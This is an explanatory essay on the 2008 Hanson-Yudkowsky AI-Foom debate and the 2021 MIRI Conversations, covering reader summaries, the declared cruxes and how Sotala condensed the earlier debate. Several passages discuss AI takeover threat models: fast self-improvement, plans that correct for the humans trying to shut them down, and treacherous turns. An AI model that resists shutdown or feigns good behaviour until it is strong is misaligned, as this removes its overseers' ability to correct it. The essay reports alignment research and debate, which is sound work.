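# Reader summaries and crux maps of long AI alignment debates

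## What were the two debates, and what have readers made of them?

The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom debate and the Late 2021 MIRI Conversations are two long written exchanges about how advanced artificial intelligence will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky took part in both. He helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, the problem of making a powerful AI pursue the goals its makers want. In 2008 he argued with the economist Robin Hanson over whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it would overtake the rest of the world. In 2021 he argued with several alignment researchers, chiefly Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano, over how hard alignment is and how abruptly AI will change things. Few people have time to read either debate in full, and many know them through reviews, summaries, lists and diagrams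 by other people.

### The 2008 exchange

The first debate ran on Overcoming Bias, a blog to which both contributed. Hanson opened it on 12 November 2008 with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to make better tools, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when it can "take over the world". He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built the computer mouse and a working hypertext system in the 1960s and hoped for this kind of compounding improvement. The team did not displace anyone, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s.

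UberTool is a company-sized version of recursive self-improvement, a process in which an AI improves the abilities it uses to make further improvements. The statistician Olle Häggström (2013), in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, quoted the simplest form of the idea, which Yudkowsky had published as a teenager in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and the researchers are themselves programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on, and the total never exceeds four years. By 2008 Yudkowsky had distanced himself from this argument and expected better software to matter more than faster hardware. Häggström had often used the argument to introduce newcomers to the idea, but came to think this was a mistake because an intelligent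 listener soon finds the flaw in it and concludes that the whole idea has been refuted.

Yudkowsky called the outcome "foom", a fast, local rise in one AI system's capability through self-improvement. The term covers both speed and place, since "local" means that one system or project pulls ahead of all the others. Econlib (2013), an economics blog, addressed both in a short post that sided with Hanson, saying that superintelligence, if it came at all, would come gradually and in many places. Readers have given quite different figures for the speed Yudkowsky meant. Häggström wrote of weeks or even hours. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, put it at anything from a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

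MIRI collected the debate in a free e-book of about 730 pages, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). The blog exchange takes up a little over 400 of those pages. By the book's table of contents, it has 55 posts: 27 by Hanson, 25 by Yudkowsky, and three by guests, two from Carl Shulman and one from the economist James Miller. Most of the rest is the transcript of a later live debate, a summary by Kaj Sotala, and a technical report of about 150 pages that Yudkowsky wrote in 2013. The whole text is about 1.19 million characters, or roughly 200,000 words.

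The e-book differs slightly from the original debate. Its editor made small corrections, moved a few posts out of date order so that the argument would flow better, and kept only the authors' comments, leaving everyone else's on the blog. Posts had also changed during the debate itself. Hanson's fourth post listed factors that let one competitor dominate the rest. In a comment under it, Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's use of "unfriendly" did not match his own. Hanson apologised, reworded the sentence, and later worked many of Yudkowsky's suggestions into the list, so the post people read today is partly his opponent's work. The old wording survives only because Yudkowsky quoted it in his complaint.

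The two met in person in June 2011 for a debate at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a history on the forum LessWrong, Dai and Crowley also describe how the first substantial summary came about. In spring 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, asked Sotala to write a summary and analysis. Sotala finished a draft that November, and the final version went into the e-book. Häggström, who leaned towards Yudkowsky's side, judged it competent and fair, though he did not see the point of printing it after the debate it summarised.

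### The 2021 conversations

Yudkowsky returned to some of the same questions thirteen years later. On 5 September 2021 he and Ngo began a text discussion on the chat service Discord, moderated by Nate Soares of MIRI. Others joined over the following weeks. Those listed on the forum page for the series, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, include Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Rohin Shah of DeepMind, and Shulman, the guest author of 2008, by then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

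Hanson was absent, and Alexander wrote that "the gradualist torch" had passed to Christiano. Gradualists think that slightly weaker versions of transformative AI, with large effects of their own, will come before transformative AI itself. This is a view about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People in these debates call a fast takeoff hard and a slow one soft. Even a slow takeoff would be fast by today's standards. Christiano's test for one is that world output doubles over some four-year stretch before it first doubles within a single year, while Alexander puts the present doubling time at about 25 years. Christiano also gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, so his position is less closely tied to Hanson's than Alexander's image suggests.

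MIRI's index to the series has fourteen entries in three parts. Twelve are chat logs or annotated documents, and two are essays. MIRI wrote a short summary of each, and together the summaries give a fair idea of what the series covers.

Ngo and Yudkowsky dominate the opening part. Their first log concerns pivotal acts, meaning actions, probably carried out with a powerful AI, that would prevent anyone else from later causing an AI catastrophe. In MIRI's summary, Yudkowsky argues that any such act would need an AI that searches through possible futures for a route to its target, and that such an AI is dangerous by default. The summary also quotes Soares, who compares a robust plan to a laser that must refocus and redirect itself to hit a distant spot through fog and mirrors. He argues that a plan with this kind of robustness will tend to correct for the humans who try to shut it down. Yudkowsky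 and Soares instead want corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets its makers correct or stop it even if they built it wrongly. In the second log, Ngo doubts that Yudkowsky's picture of such an AI is much use for prediction, and Yudkowsky expects governments to handle AI badly. Christiano and Yudkowsky then argue about takeoff, and Soares and the investor Jaan Tallinn join a discussion that includes treacherous turns, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so.

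The middle part is mainly a discussion between Christiano and Yudkowsky, with Cotra and Shulman also taking part. It covers what each side's model predicts, whether trends can be extrapolated, and why one might expect early prototypes to have little impact. It ends with a discussion of forecasting that MIRI calls a "free-for-all". This part also includes the two essays on "biological anchors", Cotra's method of forecasting when human-level AI will arrive. Yudkowsky attacks the method in one, using a fictional dialogue, and Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, defends it in the other. The closing part contains a written statement of Ngo's more hopeful view, final discussions with Ngo and with Christiano, and a log in which Shah and Yudkowsky discuss why alignment might carry over to new situations less readily than capability does.

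These summaries are uneven. MIRI gives each side of the takeoff dispute its own paragraph, but its summary of the opening log includes only Yudkowsky's argument and Soares's analogy for it, and none of Ngo's claims. About half of the entries are little more than lists of topics. The summaries work well enough for finding topics in the debates, but someone who read nothing else would know MIRI's side of the first conversation and have to guess at Ngo's.

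### Why the records are hard to read

MIRI chose to publish the logs "deliberately highly unedited and raw", to give a relatively unfiltered picture of how the participants argue. Rob Bensinger, who edited the series, fixed typing errors and a handful of confusing sentences, and moved some messages to put replies nearer to what they answered. He otherwise left the chat as the participants typed it, with timestamps. Passages from shared documents, marginal comments, emails and afterthoughts written weeks later are interspersed with the chat and distinguished by colour.

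The conversations are also long. *Two Podcast Opportunities*, a forum post from soon after the release, estimated them at about 14 hours and asked for volunteers to read them aloud, since many people would want the content but lack the time to read it. At audiobook pace, 14 hours is somewhat over 120,000 words. *AI generated podcast of the 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2025) provided a version with a distinct voice for each speaker, made by a MIRI employee who had found no good recording.

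Yudkowsky was answering particular people, which causes readers more trouble than the debates' length and layout. In a note he added to the first log in November 2021, he explained that he had come with guesses about where Ngo's objections would lie, while Ngo had come with questions. As a result, he often seems to dodge a question that he takes up later, sometimes in another segment. Someone who reads one reply on its own learns what he thought worth telling Ngo at that moment, which may not be what he would have told Christiano or put first in an essay.

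The vocabulary is hard for outsiders to follow. The term "pivotal act" appears nine minutes after Ngo's first greeting, and readers have to infer its meaning from the preceding sentences. Yudkowsky uses "consequentialism" to mean choosing actions by forecasting their results and searching for routes to an outcome, which has little to do with the ethical theory of that name. MIRI's recommended background reading includes two entire books, *Superintelligence* and *Inadequate Equilibria*. Even the participants were confused at times. In the closing discussion (Bensinger, 2022, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*), Christiano wrote that he might not understand what "mainline" meant, a word Yudkowsky had used for his central expectation of the future. Several commenters then offered definitions that did not match.

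Sixteen minutes into the first log, Ngo said that something "seems like a crux on my end", without explaining that word either. A crux is a claim that matters enough to someone's position that changing their mind about it would change their mind about the main question. *A taxonomy of cruxes* gives the example of someone who opposes school uniforms because they feel that conformity squashes creativity. If they would drop their opposition on learning that uniforms don't squash creativity, the claim about creativity is their crux. A neighbour may favour uniforms because they make the difference between rich and poor pupils less visible, and might still favour them after seeing proof that they dampen creativity. Sabien, in *Double Crux*, therefore tells people who disagree to search together for one claim that would change both their minds. The 2021 participants looked for such claims and had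 trouble finding them. McDougall (2022), in *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, called the logs "a bit hard to decipher" and blamed this trouble, and the participants' habit of talking past one another, as much as the raw format.

### What readers wrote

McDougall's text is a distillation, which restates existing material more briefly or clearly without aiming at new results. He wrote it for a distillation competition at the University of California, Berkeley, after first coming across the logs in Alexander's essay on takeoff, one of three Alexander wrote about the 2021 material. *Practically-a-book review* (Alexander, 2022) was the first of the three and discussed Ngo and Yudkowsky. Another was about biological anchors, and MIRI's newsletter advertised it in the same issue as the last of the logs. Shah had started before either McDougall or Alexander. He drafted summaries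 of the Ngo conversations for his research digest, the Alignment Newsletter, and emailed them to Ngo and Yudkowsky for checking in November 2021, before the logs came out. The published record includes those emails.

Some readers worked mainly for themselves. The page *Late 2021 MIRI conversations* on Issawiki, one person's online notebook, is a table with one column for summaries of each log and another for the owner's thoughts. Others tried to draw up crux maps, which are diagrams or structured lists that show which claims a disagreement depends on and how those claims connect. The table below lists the main texts in prose or note form, roughly by date, and omits the maps.

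| Author | Date | Source debate | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaj Sotala | Draft 2012, published 2013 | 2008 exchange and 2011 live debate | Commissioned summary and analysis, 56 pages |
| Econlib | September 2013 | The e-book | Short blog comment |
| Häggström | October 2013 | The e-book | Blog review |
| MIRI | 2021–2022 | All the 2021 conversations | Index with a short summary of each entry |
| Rohin Shah | November 2021 | Ngo and Yudkowsky | Newsletter summaries, sent to both for checking |
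| Alexander | January 2022 | Ngo and Yudkowsky | Essay |
| Scott Alexander | 2022 | The dispute over biological anchors | Essay |
| Alexander | 2022 | Christiano and Yudkowsky, with a prelude on 2008 | Essay |
| McDougall | 2022 | The group discussion of forecasting | Competition distillation |
| Issawiki | Undated | The 2021 conversations | Table of reading notes |

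## Where did the participants themselves locate their disagreements?

The readers listed in the table tried to say what the two debates were about. The participants also stopped arguing several times to say what they thought the argument depended on. Sometimes both sides accepted the answer, and at other times one side proposed it and the other thought it irrelevant. A faithful summary needs to include these statements and identify who made them.

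### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Hanson and Yudkowsky had less trouble naming their question than the later pairs did. The motion at Jane Street in 2011, as Hanson remembered it, was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger share of the world than the first movers in farming or industry had. Yudkowsky shortened this to "highly centralized" against "highly decentralized". In the transcript in their e-book, Hanson tells the audience that both of them see a local intelligence explosion as the key question and that he disputes only its probability, so a summary in which he calls such an explosion impossible is wrong. He said there was a small chance of it that somebody ought to be working on, and thought Yudkowsky was a good candidate.

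Yudkowsky's case starts from what he called optimization power, the ability to hit a small target in a very large space of possibilities. Almost every way of putting a car's parts together gives something that won't drive, so a process that arrives at a working car has searched well. Natural selection was the first process on Earth with much of this power. It eventually produced brains, which search far faster, and brains produced language, science and computers. Neither selection nor the brain has changed much in how it works, because the genes that selection favors do not redesign selection, and science has not so far rewritten the brain.

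An AI that could rewrite its own code would break this pattern, because any gain in its ability would make it better at finding the next gain. Yudkowsky credited the basic loop to the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out that a machine smarter than its designers would also be better than they are at designing machines. Yudkowsky expected the loop to change the shape of growth as well as its speed. In his toy model, computing power y equals e^t while the researchers are ordinary people, so it grows at the rate e^t. If the researchers instead run on the computers they design, Yudkowsky replaced t with y in the growth rate, which gives dy/dt = e^y. The solution is y = −ln(C − t), where C is a constant, and it goes to infinity at time C. He presented the model as naive and valid only for as long as chip progress would have stayed exponential anyway.

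Yudkowsky saw no reason why improvements should become hard to find at about the human level, which would stall the loop. He argued that if a smaller change to a chimpanzee had been enough to produce a technological civilisation, people would be having the conversation at that lower level of intelligence. Human neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors, and human scientists spend most of their thinking on red herrings and silly ideas. He guessed that correcting such flaws would speed up the thinking part of science at least a thousandfold. The last step of the argument is that this could happen in one place. If intelligence comes mostly from a few deep insights into how to learn, one team can have them first, and a small group of programmers and a large pool of online data can teach its AI the rest.

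The two men had reached the heart of this disagreement within four days. On 16 November 2008, Yudkowsky responded to Hanson's list of factors that let one competitor dominate the others. He accepted every factor and proposed some more, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He wrote that he focused mostly on recursivity and the curve of self-improvement, and that they explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the word "recursivity", and that he did not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

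*Seq Rerun Stuck In Throat* records that on 30 November Hanson tried to set out Yudkowsky's position and the parts of it he thought unsupported. People kept asking him to return to the core, so he tried again on 10 December in a post titled "What Core Argument?" and answered that there was "just not much there".

Hanson wanted abstractions with a track record. In another post, "Test Near, Apply Far", he argued that people should test new abstractions on familiar cases, where data are plentiful, before applying them to the distant future. Growth equations like Yudkowsky's did not persuade him because in real economies dozens of factors speed one another up, and the result is nearly always plain exponential growth. Anyone can get an equation that runs to infinity by picking two of those factors and leaving out everything else, including diminishing returns. In his view, a real foom would need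 a feedback loop much stronger than all the effects that damp it.

Yudkowsky thought Hanson's categories deserved the same suspicion. In *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), he objected that using the one word "singularity" for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI came very close to settling the argument by definition. Hanson replied in a comment that the abstractions he relied on most came from the economic growth literature. Yudkowsky later wrote that he doubted they really disagreed about a rule against "unvetted abstractions".

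Hanson took from that literature a historical record of three great jumps, each of which made growth a hundred or more times faster. The first humans displaced nearly all their rivals. Farming spread about half through farmers taking over land and half through neighbours copying and interbreeding with them. Edinburgh gained something from being early in the Industrial Revolution and northern Europe gained more, but they needed each other and a large economy around them. First movers had therefore won less each time, which Hanson put down mainly to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky wanted to include the origin of life and the origin of human minds, which both look much more like takeovers. With so few cases, the answer depends mostly on which ones are counted.

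They also disagreed about what a mind is made of. Hanson thought that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart's team little, because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and these insights accumulate across a big community of builders and users. If minds are like that too, an AI project has to draw on content from everyone else, and the change will involve the whole economy. Yudkowsky held that intelligence is mostly architecture, an ability to learn things rather than a stock of things already learned. At Jane Street he pointed out that AI projects tended to write their own code and use little of one another's content. He compared them to species, whose members share genes only with each other.

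Both treated this as a crux of the debate. Yudkowsky had spent a day asking himself how much of AI "compresses to large insights" and how much is "unavoidable nitty-gritty". Hanson quoted the question and what he took to be the answer, and complained that it did not address the relative importance of architecture and content. Yudkowsky replied that the passage was not about that question.

"What Core Argument?" also gives Yudkowsky a stronger claim than he accepted. In it, Hanson says Yudkowsky predicted growth of over twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. Yudkowsky answered that this didn't sound right. He expected some years of work to bring an AI to the critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology, and more after that. They differed partly because Hanson was counting total capacity to do things, something like economic output,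 while Yudkowsky was counting cognitive work. They made no progress on what the returns to that work would be. Hanson could not see why visible flaws in human thought meant that improvements would be easy to make, and wrote that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

Yudkowsky published his closing statement, "What I Think, If Not Why", the next day. It lists his positions without defending them. He wrote that a foom lasting two years would serve his argument as well as one lasting a week. A 2 GHz processor performs about 10^15 sequential operations in a week and about 10^19 in a century, and he considered that whole range narrow. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible halfway through a two-year foom, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but not unheard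 of.

Nine of the list's fourteen points are about whether the AI would be friendly and who would choose its values. Yudkowsky insisted that the programmers should have the AI work out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, rather than write their own values into it. Hanson answered that many people would still see an attempt to build an AI that takes over the world as an act of war against them. Yudkowsky compared his plan to splitting a pie into equal shares when one could have seized the whole thing. A summary that covers only the speed of takeoff leaves out most of his closing post.

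Yudkowsky also had a theory of why he and Hanson had failed to agree. Both knew Aumann's theorem, by which two rational people who trust each other's rationality cannot knowingly keep disagreeing. In practice, Yudkowsky wrote, the argument moves on to how far each person should trust his own judgement, and then "trails off into psychoanalysis and noise". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated the technical part of the dispute as a set of open questions about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", which is probably the fairest short name for what he and Hanson left unsettled.

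### Ngo and Yudkowsky

In *3rd discussion*, his own summary of one of the talks, Ngo returned to the complaint about abstractions and compared Yudkowsky's 2008 claims about recursive self-improvement with his 2021 claims about consequentialism. Ngo said that each relied on one very powerful abstraction and neglected how messy such things become in the real world. He thought this led Yudkowsky to expect a jump from a little self-improvement or consequentialism to a lot, without much time in between for people to learn and prepare. He cited deep learning as evidence that this reasoning had already failed once, since AI had become powerful without rewriting itself.

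According to Ngo's summary, which Yudkowsky had not yet checked, Yudkowsky replied that he had never claimed self-improvement would bring AI to human-level generality, so its absence so far was little evidence against the idea. He added that consequentialism was a much simpler idea than self-improvement and less likely to be overturned by the next surprise.

Ngo then asked for novel predictions from expected utility theory, the theory that a rational agent weighs how much it wants each outcome by how likely that outcome is. Yudkowsky answered that it predicts people will want some things more than others and will prefer actions likely to get them what they want. He granted that this was not an advance prediction, and compared the theory to evolutionary psychology, which explains a lot about human minds but seldom yields anything new to test. Science has only two major examples of general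 optimizers, natural selection and humans, and he thought people had to reason from those as best they could. Ngo found it strange that a theory could yield so many claims nobody can check yet and so few that people can check now. He thought falsifiable predictions were about the only reliable protection against falling for an elegant theory, while Yudkowsky thought the demand for them in this case was an excuse.

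Ngo wrote that, as in the foom debate, the two sides' "different underlying attitudes towards high-level abstractions" had limited what they could settle about specifics, and that such attitudes are hard even to pin down. A commenter quoted this diagnosis to begin an exchange in MIRI's final thread for questions about the whole series. Ngo thought Yudkowsky's intuitions about intelligence were not compelling enough to support the conclusions Yudkowsky drew from them, though he did not find them too implausible. He advised people to stop debating Yudkowsky's worldview for now and try to inhabit it deeply enough to rederive its conclusions, hoping this would reveal clearer cruxes.

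Yudkowsky's side of this difference, which came up in the same thread, was that any consistent story about underlying mechanisms gives a gloomier forecast than people get by freely combining features they would like the future to have. One commenter explained the worry by pointing out that showing 14 is even and 7 is odd does not show that a number can be both. On this view, hopeful scenarios combine properties that no single world could have. Shah, who had earlier reduced Yudkowsky's argument to four steps, said he did not understand why this would hold for every consistent story.

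Ngo had spent much of the debate questioning Yudkowsky, so on 25 September 2021 he shared a document that set out his own case, and the others commented in the margins. It begins with the observation that systems far less general than people had expected mastered chess, Go, StarCraft and protein folding. Ngo thought this pattern would continue until after AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many kinds of scientific research. Yudkowsky objected to less of this than Ngo had predicted. He accepted that an AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis "before the world ends", but he would not accept the same for designing nanomachinery because, unlike a proof, it could support a pivotal act.

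These forecasts rested on different ideas of what a language model was doing. Yudkowsky described GPT-3, the leading model at the time, as a shallow memoriser of patterns. Ngo placed memorising patterns and general intelligence on a single spectrum. He argued that a system that has to memorise more and more patterns must begin to understand them abstractly, and that if the patterns come from the real world, it gradually builds a model of that world. He admitted that he had been closer to Yudkowsky's view until the GPT models appeared, and that his current view deserved less credit because he had formed it after the fact. Yudkowsky accepted the point about memorising but denied that it showed GPT-like designs could keep deepening until they matched people.

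Yudkowsky's main evidence for a sharp transition was the gap between chimpanzees and humans, which Ngo tried to explain without such a transition. He argued that the brains are too similar, and the species split too recently, for a major change of algorithm. He attributed the gap instead to humans' larger brains, a range of small adaptations that make them attend to and imitate one another, and a rich culture to learn from. Because AIs train on human culture from the start, he argued, later systems will not make a sudden gain from acquiring it. He also thought chimps have a fair amount of general intelligence that they don't apply to useful work, so he predicted that chimps with human motivations, raised in a human culture, could do a range of manual jobs and perhaps operate machinery.

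Shulman noted in the margin that other skills might also produce jumps, such as the ability to carry out long chains of reasoning correctly. The arithmetic supports this, since cutting the chance of error at each step from 1% to 0.1% raises the chance of getting a 100-step chain right from about 37% to about 90%.

The document also covers whether less agentic systems would be safer. Ngo imagined an AI trained only to answer questions, which it could do at a human level. He thought it would be generally intelligent but have about as much trouble acting in the world as chimps have doing science. Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher, doubted the analogy because predicting the world and influencing it seemed to her much more alike than chimp society and science. Yudkowsky objected that a machine that produces plans becomes an agent as soon as someone connects its output to a motor. He also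 asked, if Ngo meant a machine that answers only certain questions, which ones would be enough to save the world without "dangerously generalizing internal engines".

Ngo thought a catastrophe, if one happened, would most likely come from AIs trained to pursue long-term goals in rich environments. He thought such AIs were a long way off because feedback on long-term goals is slow, and he expected AIs trained on limited tasks to change the strategic situation first. To compare expectations about governments, he proposed a scale of past efforts, from the ban on chemical and biological weapons through the Apollo programme to the Second World War. He guessed that the United States and China could stop any other country from leading in AI with about as much competent effort as the weapons ban had taken. Yudkowsky called this "wholly false" and said the effort required would be closer to that of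 the First World War.

In his debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that he had a more detailed picture of what GPT-like systems lacked but chose not to share it. He said the world would not benefit if he won the debate by correctly listing what was missing, since the list would help people build the thing he feared. He also would not make up a wrong list to persuade people. Ngo said this seemed like a big sticking point in the whole debate and asked how they could get round it. Readers who find Yudkowsky's account of intelligence vague are partly reacting to this omission, which a summary cannot fill in.

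### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Christiano set out his doubling test in an essay called "Takeoff Speeds", three years before the conversations. He predicted that a four-year doubling would be complete before the first one-year doubling began. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, against the 3 or 4% he quoted for 2021. He reasoned that before the decisive system arrives, a slightly worse one will have done nearly as well. If some AI could foom in a day, then years earlier another could have done it in a month. He expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they are, and each doubling after that to take less time than the last, perhaps a year, then six months, then three.

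Yudkowsky took the other side without hesitation. He expected growth to stay at about 5% until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds", and called it "massively overdetermined" that no four-year doubling would come first. But he did not think output was the right thing to measure. He said regulation holds the economy back more than technology does, so an AI that could build houses cheaply would make little difference where building them is illegal. Near the end of their first evening, he suspected that an important crux lay hidden behind the talk about GDP, because caring about GDP felt alien to him. Christiano's main update from that evening was that Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to come from nowhere with a hugely profitable AI, even if someone could do so with one that ended the world. That removed the easiest way to tell their views apart in advance.

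The doubling test was therefore more Christiano's crux than a shared one, and Yudkowsky could never collect on a bet over it, because he would win only if nobody was left to pay him. They did find some evidence that both would accept. Yudkowsky said that spending of more than $50 billion on a single AGI project would begin to favor Christiano's view slightly. He said total spending of $10 trillion, about what Christiano expected, would fit Christiano's view perhaps twenty times better than his own. Christiano said that slow growth of the AI industry would favor Yudkowsky's view, as would AI that looked very smart but added little value.

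The test reflected a deeper dispute about how efficiently industries find improvements. In Christiano's experience, big jumps happen where few people are working. As a technology comes to matter, more people and money come in, the easy improvements get found, and progress becomes steadier. Yudkowsky answered that important inventions often begin in a small part of a large field, as the Wright brothers' aircraft and the first atomic pile did. He said Christiano's forecast required a world with no "secrets" about the path to AGI, using the investor Peter Thiel's term for valuable things that are knowable but not widely known. He added that he had seen markets react late even to Covid.

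Christiano and Yudkowsky used the board game Go as one of their test cases. Christiano first estimated that DeepMind's AlphaZero was about five or six years ahead of the earlier trend. He then recalculated using Elo points, the rating system for chess and Go players. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012, equal to sixteen years of progress at that rate. After allowing for extra hardware and flaws in the ratings, he settled on about ten years ahead of trend and agreed that this was "a lot bigger than 5". He still thought the jump was ordinary, because hardly anyone had invested in Go before a large laboratory did. Yudkowsky replied that AGI might come from a similarly neglected area.

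Yudkowsky pressed the point later with EfficientZero, a system that learned Atari games from 100,000 frames of play. By one estimate, its closest predecessor would have needed about four times as many. Christiano was not much surprised, since few people had worked on that benchmark. Yudkowsky then asked whether it was a "load-bearing assumption" of Christiano's worldview that the research leading to world-shaking AI must lie in the mainstream. Christiano said that something like it definitely was. He said a single AI application at anything close to transformative scale would falsify his view if it came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field. This is one of the clearest examples in the 2021 logs of a crux in the strict sense.

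The two also disagreed about the nature of intelligence. Yudkowsky believed in a core of generality, a mechanism that evolution found while selecting for making handaxes and outwitting rivals, and that turned out to work for building spaceships too. He thought GPT-3 lacked it and that larger versions of the same design would not acquire it. Christiano did not think any such mechanism was missing, and expected the models to "gracefully glide up" to human level. He guessed that GPT-5, then hypothetical, would be able to foom if someone asked it to, though it would take a long time. "That sure is an underlying difference", Yudkowsky wrote. The same dispute included whether there is a threshold at which self-improvement takes off. Christiano had called this "the real disagreement" on the first evening, and complained that it led to few differences in their predictions about what would happen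 before the end.

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for evidence in animals, as Ngo had. Christiano attributed the gap between chimps and humans mainly to brain size. Yudkowsky asked why elephants and dinosaurs had not become as intelligent first, since a big brain would be a smaller burden relative to their large bodies. Christiano replied that birds are smart with small brains that need few resources, so evolution evidently does not produce everything that animals' bodies could support. He was willing to accept one change in the human line as large as the invention of the transformer, the design behind GPT-3, if Yudkowsky would accept about ten such changes further back. Yudkowsky suggested 27 and 243 instead. Christiano said "Sure", though he soon added that 27 was not really plausible. Yudkowsky had thought he was stating a difference, and wrote that he was "again feeling confused about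 cruxes".

Soares observed that each side had trouble using the other's model, and the logs contain several examples. Yudkowsky said he could not pass an ideological Turing test for one passage in "Takeoff Speeds", meaning that he could not state its view well enough for someone who held it to accept the statement as their own. When Christiano spoke of AI becoming "roughly as fast as the humans" at research, Yudkowsky doubted that he could express the idea in a short sentence in his own terms. At one point Christiano could not tell whether Yudkowsky failed to understand him, was not trying, or understood and was being annoying. He also complained that Yudkowsky claimed a better track record without naming predictions on which they differed, and he offered to bet on almost any topic Yudkowsky chose. Yudkowsky found it hard to choose one because both of them would start from the same trend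 lines when predicting the near future.

Yudkowsky thought the deeper difference might be one of style. In his view, people look back at events that shocked everyone at the time, find a line that fits them, and conclude that the future will be just as orderly. He and Christiano tested this on a forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in a 1988 book that a $10 million supercomputer would have enough power for a humanlike mind by 2010, and that a $1,000 home machine would match it two decades later. Yudkowsky saw this as a failed forecast for 2010, while Christiano saw it as a forecast for about 2030 that still looked good. Christiano thought the fundamental question was whether he would do better or worse by reasoning as Yudkowsky did, and he wanted to settle it with predictions made in advance.

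Christiano called his worry about alignment "nearly totally orthogonal to takeoff speed", because people can easily create competitors with different goals at any pace, although a fast takeoff makes early preparation more useful. He rejected the idea that a gradual takeoff is a reason for optimism about alignment. Much of Yudkowsky's fear, by contrast, came from expecting AI to hit harder and faster than anyone could adjust to.

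### The declared cruxes

In the list below, "both" means that each side treated the point as one on which the disagreement turned.

1. Hanson and Yudkowsky: whether one small project could outgrow the rest of the world. Both.
2. Hanson and Yudkowsky: how much of intelligence comes from a few insights about architecture and how much from accumulated content. Both.
3. Hanson and Yudkowsky: whether an abstraction needs testing on familiar cases before it can support a forecast. Hanson only.
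4. Ngo and Yudkowsky: whether consequentialism deserves so much confidence without successful advance predictions. Ngo only.
5. Ngo and Yudkowsky: what the gap between chimps and humans shows about general intelligence. Both.
6. Ngo and Yudkowsky: whether an AI that only answers questions could do enough to save the world and still be safe. Yudkowsky only, in this form.
7. Christiano and Yudkowsky: whether a four-year doubling of world output will come before the first one-year doubling. Christiano only; Yudkowsky took the other side but thought output the wrong measure.
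8. Christiano and Yudkowsky: whether the research that leads to AGI must lie in a crowded, well-funded mainstream. Both.
9. Christiano and Yudkowsky: whether there is a core of generality that systems like GPT-3 lack. Both.
10. Christiano and Yudkowsky: whether extrapolating trends is a sound way to reason about AGI. Both, though they found no agreed way to test it.

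## How was the 2008 debate condensed, and what did that change?

Luke Muehlhauser asked Kaj Sotala to summarize and analyze about 480 pages of material, made up of the blog exchange and the transcript of the Jane Street debate. At one stage, Sotala's outline alone ran to 28 pages. He posted a draft, *A summary of the Hanson-Yudkowsky FOOM debate*, on LessWrong in November 2012. The final version, dated 28 January 2013, is about an eighth as long as the material it covers and begins on page 505 of the e-book by Hanson and Yudkowsky. According to the Alignment Forum's page history, editors later moved the e-book to the top of their own page on the debate and recommended it as the best resource for most newcomers.

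Readers of the draft seem to have influenced the final text. Sotala explains Yudkowsky's idea of optimization power by comparing the problem of specifying a molecule that contains carbon with that of specifying an arrangement of atoms equivalent to a living cat. One commenter asked him to stress how the number of goal states compares with the total number of states. The printed version does this in nearly the commenter's words and adds a fraction for each problem, such as all possible molecules with carbon divided by all possible molecules.

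The chapter opens with a note that it contains many direct quotations, "not all of which are marked as such". For example, Hanson's list of fifteen factors that let one competitor pull ahead appears almost word for word without quotation marks. Much of the text is closer to an edited selection than a paraphrase, so Sotala's choice and ordering of material matter more than his wording.

### From date order to topic order

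Sotala arranged the debate by topic rather than in the order of the posts. After an introduction and a two-page overview, he sets out Yudkowsky's case in three sections on optimization power, recursive self-improvement and hard takeoff. Hanson's objections and Yudkowsky's replies follow under the heading "Questioning Optimization Power". Sotala then turns to Hanson's own scenario, in which digital emulations of human brains cause a fast but widely shared burst of growth. The last three sections before the wrap-up cover architecture and content, whether AIs could trade what they learn, and whether progress would be local.

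From Hanson's scenario onwards, the roles are partly reversed. Hanson opens the section on architecture, for instance, and Yudkowsky objects. But Sotala includes almost no objection to the scenario itself. In the five pages he gives it, he reports only that Yudkowsky does not disagree with the list of fifteen factors. He leaves out the factors Yudkowsky had wanted to add, including recursivity.

The scenario had met more opposition than Sotala reports. Carl Shulman wrote two guest posts about it, but Sotala doesn't use them or mention Shulman. Sotala also omits an exchange at Jane Street, where Yudkowsky put one of Shulman's ideas to Hanson, that whoever had emulations running 10% faster would soon control the entire market. Hanson answered that even being twice as good at one thing is not often a big advantage. Yudkowsky conceded the point "in real life, but only because the market is inefficient".

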